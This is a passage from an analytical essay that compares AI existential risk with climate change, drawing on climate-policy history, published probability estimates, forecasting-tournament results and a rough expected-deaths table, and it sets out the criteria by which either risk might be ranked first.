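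Its account of how climate policy succeeded has held up better. Carbon prices were hard to enact and often had many loopholes, so most progress came from a mix of efficiency standards, subsidies, research grants and rebates. The post predicts that AI policy will need a similar mix. It also recommends building organisations and relationships with politicians before anyone knows exactly which laws to pass, as climate groups did for decades before the 2022 US climate spending law.

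### Will AI companies follow the oil companies?

Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville, Anthony Barrett and Gary Ackerman looked for lessons for AI in four older risks: biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the American research group that Baum leads, summarises their 2022 chapter in *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*. From global warming they drew the warning that AI companies could play down the danger of their products, as the fossil-fuel industry tried to do.

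They also drew some general lessons. People may not act on a risk just because it is extremely severe. Their incentives and cultural outlook influence how they see a risk, perhaps most strongly when its size is uncertain. Success in reducing a risk often depends on winning over those who stand to lose from the effort, as when DuPont came to support limits on CFCs.

In September 2026, Heatmap News' *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* compared Anthropic with the oil company Exxon. Robson quotes the article's account of Exxon's history in *Artificial insinuations*. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Exxon's scientists concluded that burning fossil fuels could have catastrophic effects, and one warned that hard choices about energy might become critical within five to ten years. The company led a large research effort that confirmed the science. In the late 1980s its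 chief executive changed course, and Exxon began a campaign to persuade the public that the science was unsettled.

Robson, who thinks the alarm about both risks is exaggerated, replies that nobody could have hidden climate change, because scientists, politicians and journalists have talked about it constantly for 30 years. That is a fair point about secrecy, but it doesn't address the charge that Exxon spread doubt about something people had already heard of.

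So far AI companies have behaved differently. Anthropic's chief executive and many of its researchers warn about their own technology in public. But The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* reports that the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulations that would protect it from competitors. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry. A warning can serve a company's interests and still be true. However, Exxon was fairly open about climate science for years before it changed course, and AI companies could also become less open when a law threatens their income.

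### The dispute of autumn 2026

According to The Nation, the latest argument began on 8 September, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed, putting the chance above 10 percent within ten years. Commentators soon asked whether AI had replaced climate change as the greatest threat.

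Earlier that year, Daniel Raimi of the research group Resources for the Future wrote in Resources that AI is "like climate change on steroids". He argued that both risks are global, possibly irreversible and possibly existential, but that the worst of AI could come within years. He says he doesn't know how likely the worst outcomes are, and relies on Weitzman's tail argument. The earlier sections support him on speed and irreversibility. Weitzman's argument supports the word "steroids" less well, because it is a reason to take both risks seriously but can't rank them without probabilities.

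In late September the New York Times reporter Chico Harlan asked several researchers to compare the two risks. Toby Ord told him that AI is the bigger danger among things that could end humanity. Leah Stokes, who studies environmental policy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had argued the opposite a week earlier. She complained that AI was taking all the attention while climate change was already killing people, citing that summer's heatwaves in Europe and a disaster in Nepal in August.

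Ord and Stokes can both be right, because Ord was talking about survival and Stokes about deaths today. Bhattacharya and Bera come closer to a direct disagreement in *Our house is on fire*, a newsletter on climate change. They say the 10 to 25 percent odds quoted for an AI disaster deserve attention despite an unscientific mathematical basis, but they argue that people should fear climate change more.

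Katherine Richardson, who studies the Earth system at the University of Copenhagen, told Harlan that most human progress has happened within a narrow range of temperatures. Nobody knows whether people could thrive in a world 2 or 3 °C warmer, and she worries that feedbacks could take warming out of human control. Her doubts about how well people would cope are reasonable, but her comparison with losing control of AI is weaker, because people could still cut emissions in a much hotter world.

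Hattiangadi and colleagues, who dismiss the danger from AI, reverse Ord's ranking. They call climate change an existential risk, citing a United Nations report that warming could reach 2.8 °C by 2100. But they demand a precise route to AGI, and a sceptic could ask them for a precise route from 2.8 °C of warming to the end of humanity, which would also be very hard to supply.

### Estimates on one scale

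In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 for AI that doesn't share human aims and about 1 in 1,000 for climate change. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure were three times too high and the climate figure three times too low, AI would still be about 11 times as likely to cause such a catastrophe. Larger errors are possible, though, because both numbers are one person's judgment.

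*Climate change problem profile*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a guess that climate change adds something like 1 in 1,000 to the danger of extinction from other causes, such as war. This guess agrees with Ord's, but the two may not be independent. One commenter says that essentially no serious researcher sees a significant chance that climate change could cause extinction directly.

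Physical evidence has also made extreme warming look less likely. According to *Climate change and longtermism*, a book-length report, current policies once seemed likely to lead to about 4 °C of warming, with a more than 10 percent chance of 6 °C. Its current estimate is about 2.7 °C, with roughly a 5 percent chance of 4 °C and well under a 1 percent chance of 6 °C. In 2024 Ord also counted lower expected emissions and a narrower range for climate sensitivity as good news about the worst cases.

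In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 people to make forecasts and try to persuade one another. About half were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 percent and 2.1 percent. The gap between the two groups barely narrowed over months of debate.

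The tournament's main risk estimates covered AI, nuclear war and pathogens but not climate change, so they aren't enough by themselves to compare AI with climate change. The institute has since checked some of the short-term forecasts. In 2022 the median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to doubt the timing of their AI forecasts, though faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI will kill anyone.

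A rough comparison of expected deaths depends heavily on whose AI estimate is right. In 2014 the World Health Organization projected that climate change would cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from heat, malnutrition, malaria and diarrhoea. If that rate held from now until 2100, about 19 million people would die. If the climate catastrophe to which Ord gives a 1 in 1,000 chance killed all 8 billion people, it would add 8 million expected deaths, for a total of about 27 million.

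| Source of the AI estimate | Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | 0.38% | 30 million |
| Median AI expert, 2022 | 3% | 240 million |
| Ord, 2020, if every catastrophe killed everyone | 10% | 800 million |

The two risks come out about equal with the superforecasters' figure, and AI is far worse with either of the others. The count leaves out AI disasters that kill fewer people, climate deaths from floods, storms and wars, and people not yet born. Counting future people would make extinction matter much more than any other outcome, and would make AI the worse risk even with the superforecasters' figure.

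### Choosing what to count

The next table shows which risk comes first under each of six criteria.

| Criterion | Which comes first | Who stresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending humanity | AI, on most published estimates | Ord, Second Thoughts |
| Certainty of harm | Climate change | Stokes, Bhattacharya and Bera |
| Deaths today | Climate change, unless military AI counts | Stokes, The Nation |
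| Time left to act | AI, if fast forecasts are right | Raimi, Hopkins |
| Proven solutions | Climate change | Harlan |
| Conflict between generations | Climate change | Ojanen |

Even a ranking by present harm could put either risk first. The Nation ranks AI by what it already does for the people who control it, and cites a 2024 investigation that reported that the Israeli army used an AI tool called Lavender to list people to kill in Gaza. The army disputed the account. These deaths come from AI working as its users intend, so they are little evidence about loss of control, but a ranking by present harm can hardly leave them out.

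Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* describes how climate campaigners moved from warning about an uncertain future to presenting climate change as a catastrophe already under way. This made their case easier to defend against people who exaggerated the scientific doubts. Few people warning about losing control of AI could make the same shift, because the harm they fear most hasn't happened.

Whether a problem has proven solutions is an equally ambiguous guide. Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t*, calls climate change a failure of will and AI a failure of knowledge. A donor who wants a reliable result might therefore prefer climate change, while one who wants to fill a gap might prefer AI. If Ord's figures are right and $1 billion would remove one thousandth of either risk, the money would do a hundred times as much good against AI, counting only existential risk.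 But if nobody knows how to spend it usefully on AI, it would do more good against climate change.

Some writers deny that people can rank these risks at all. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter on world politics, argues that both involve uncertainty too deep for calculation, partly because nobody can know what science will discover later. It also objects to calling environmental damage an externality, since people live inside the systems they are changing. Economists use that word for costs that a price leaves out, so this objection does not undermine the externality argument. The point about uncertainty is stronger for AI than for climate change, where scientists have narrowed the range of likely warming.

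Many people also judge both risks in the same way. According to Harlan, Trump dismissed the AI warnings as coming from the people who had said climate change would end the world. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* extends its writers' long-standing doubts about environmental catastrophe to AI, and argues that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. This fits the lesson Baum and his colleagues draw, that people's outlook affects how they see an uncertain risk. If someone would have said much the same about any predicted catastrophe, we may learn little about AI from their view of it.

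Ranking one risk first also doesn't mean neglecting the other. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* argues that waiting for AI to fix the climate would be a gamble, because AI might not be revolutionary and climate change might remain very hard to solve. The two problems hardly compete for money, because AI safety research could grow many times over and still cost a small fraction of the energy transition. They compete much more for political attention. The week Harlan wrote, Trump and Xi, who lead the two countries that emit the most greenhouse gases, were expected to discuss AI safety in Washington, but probably not climate change.
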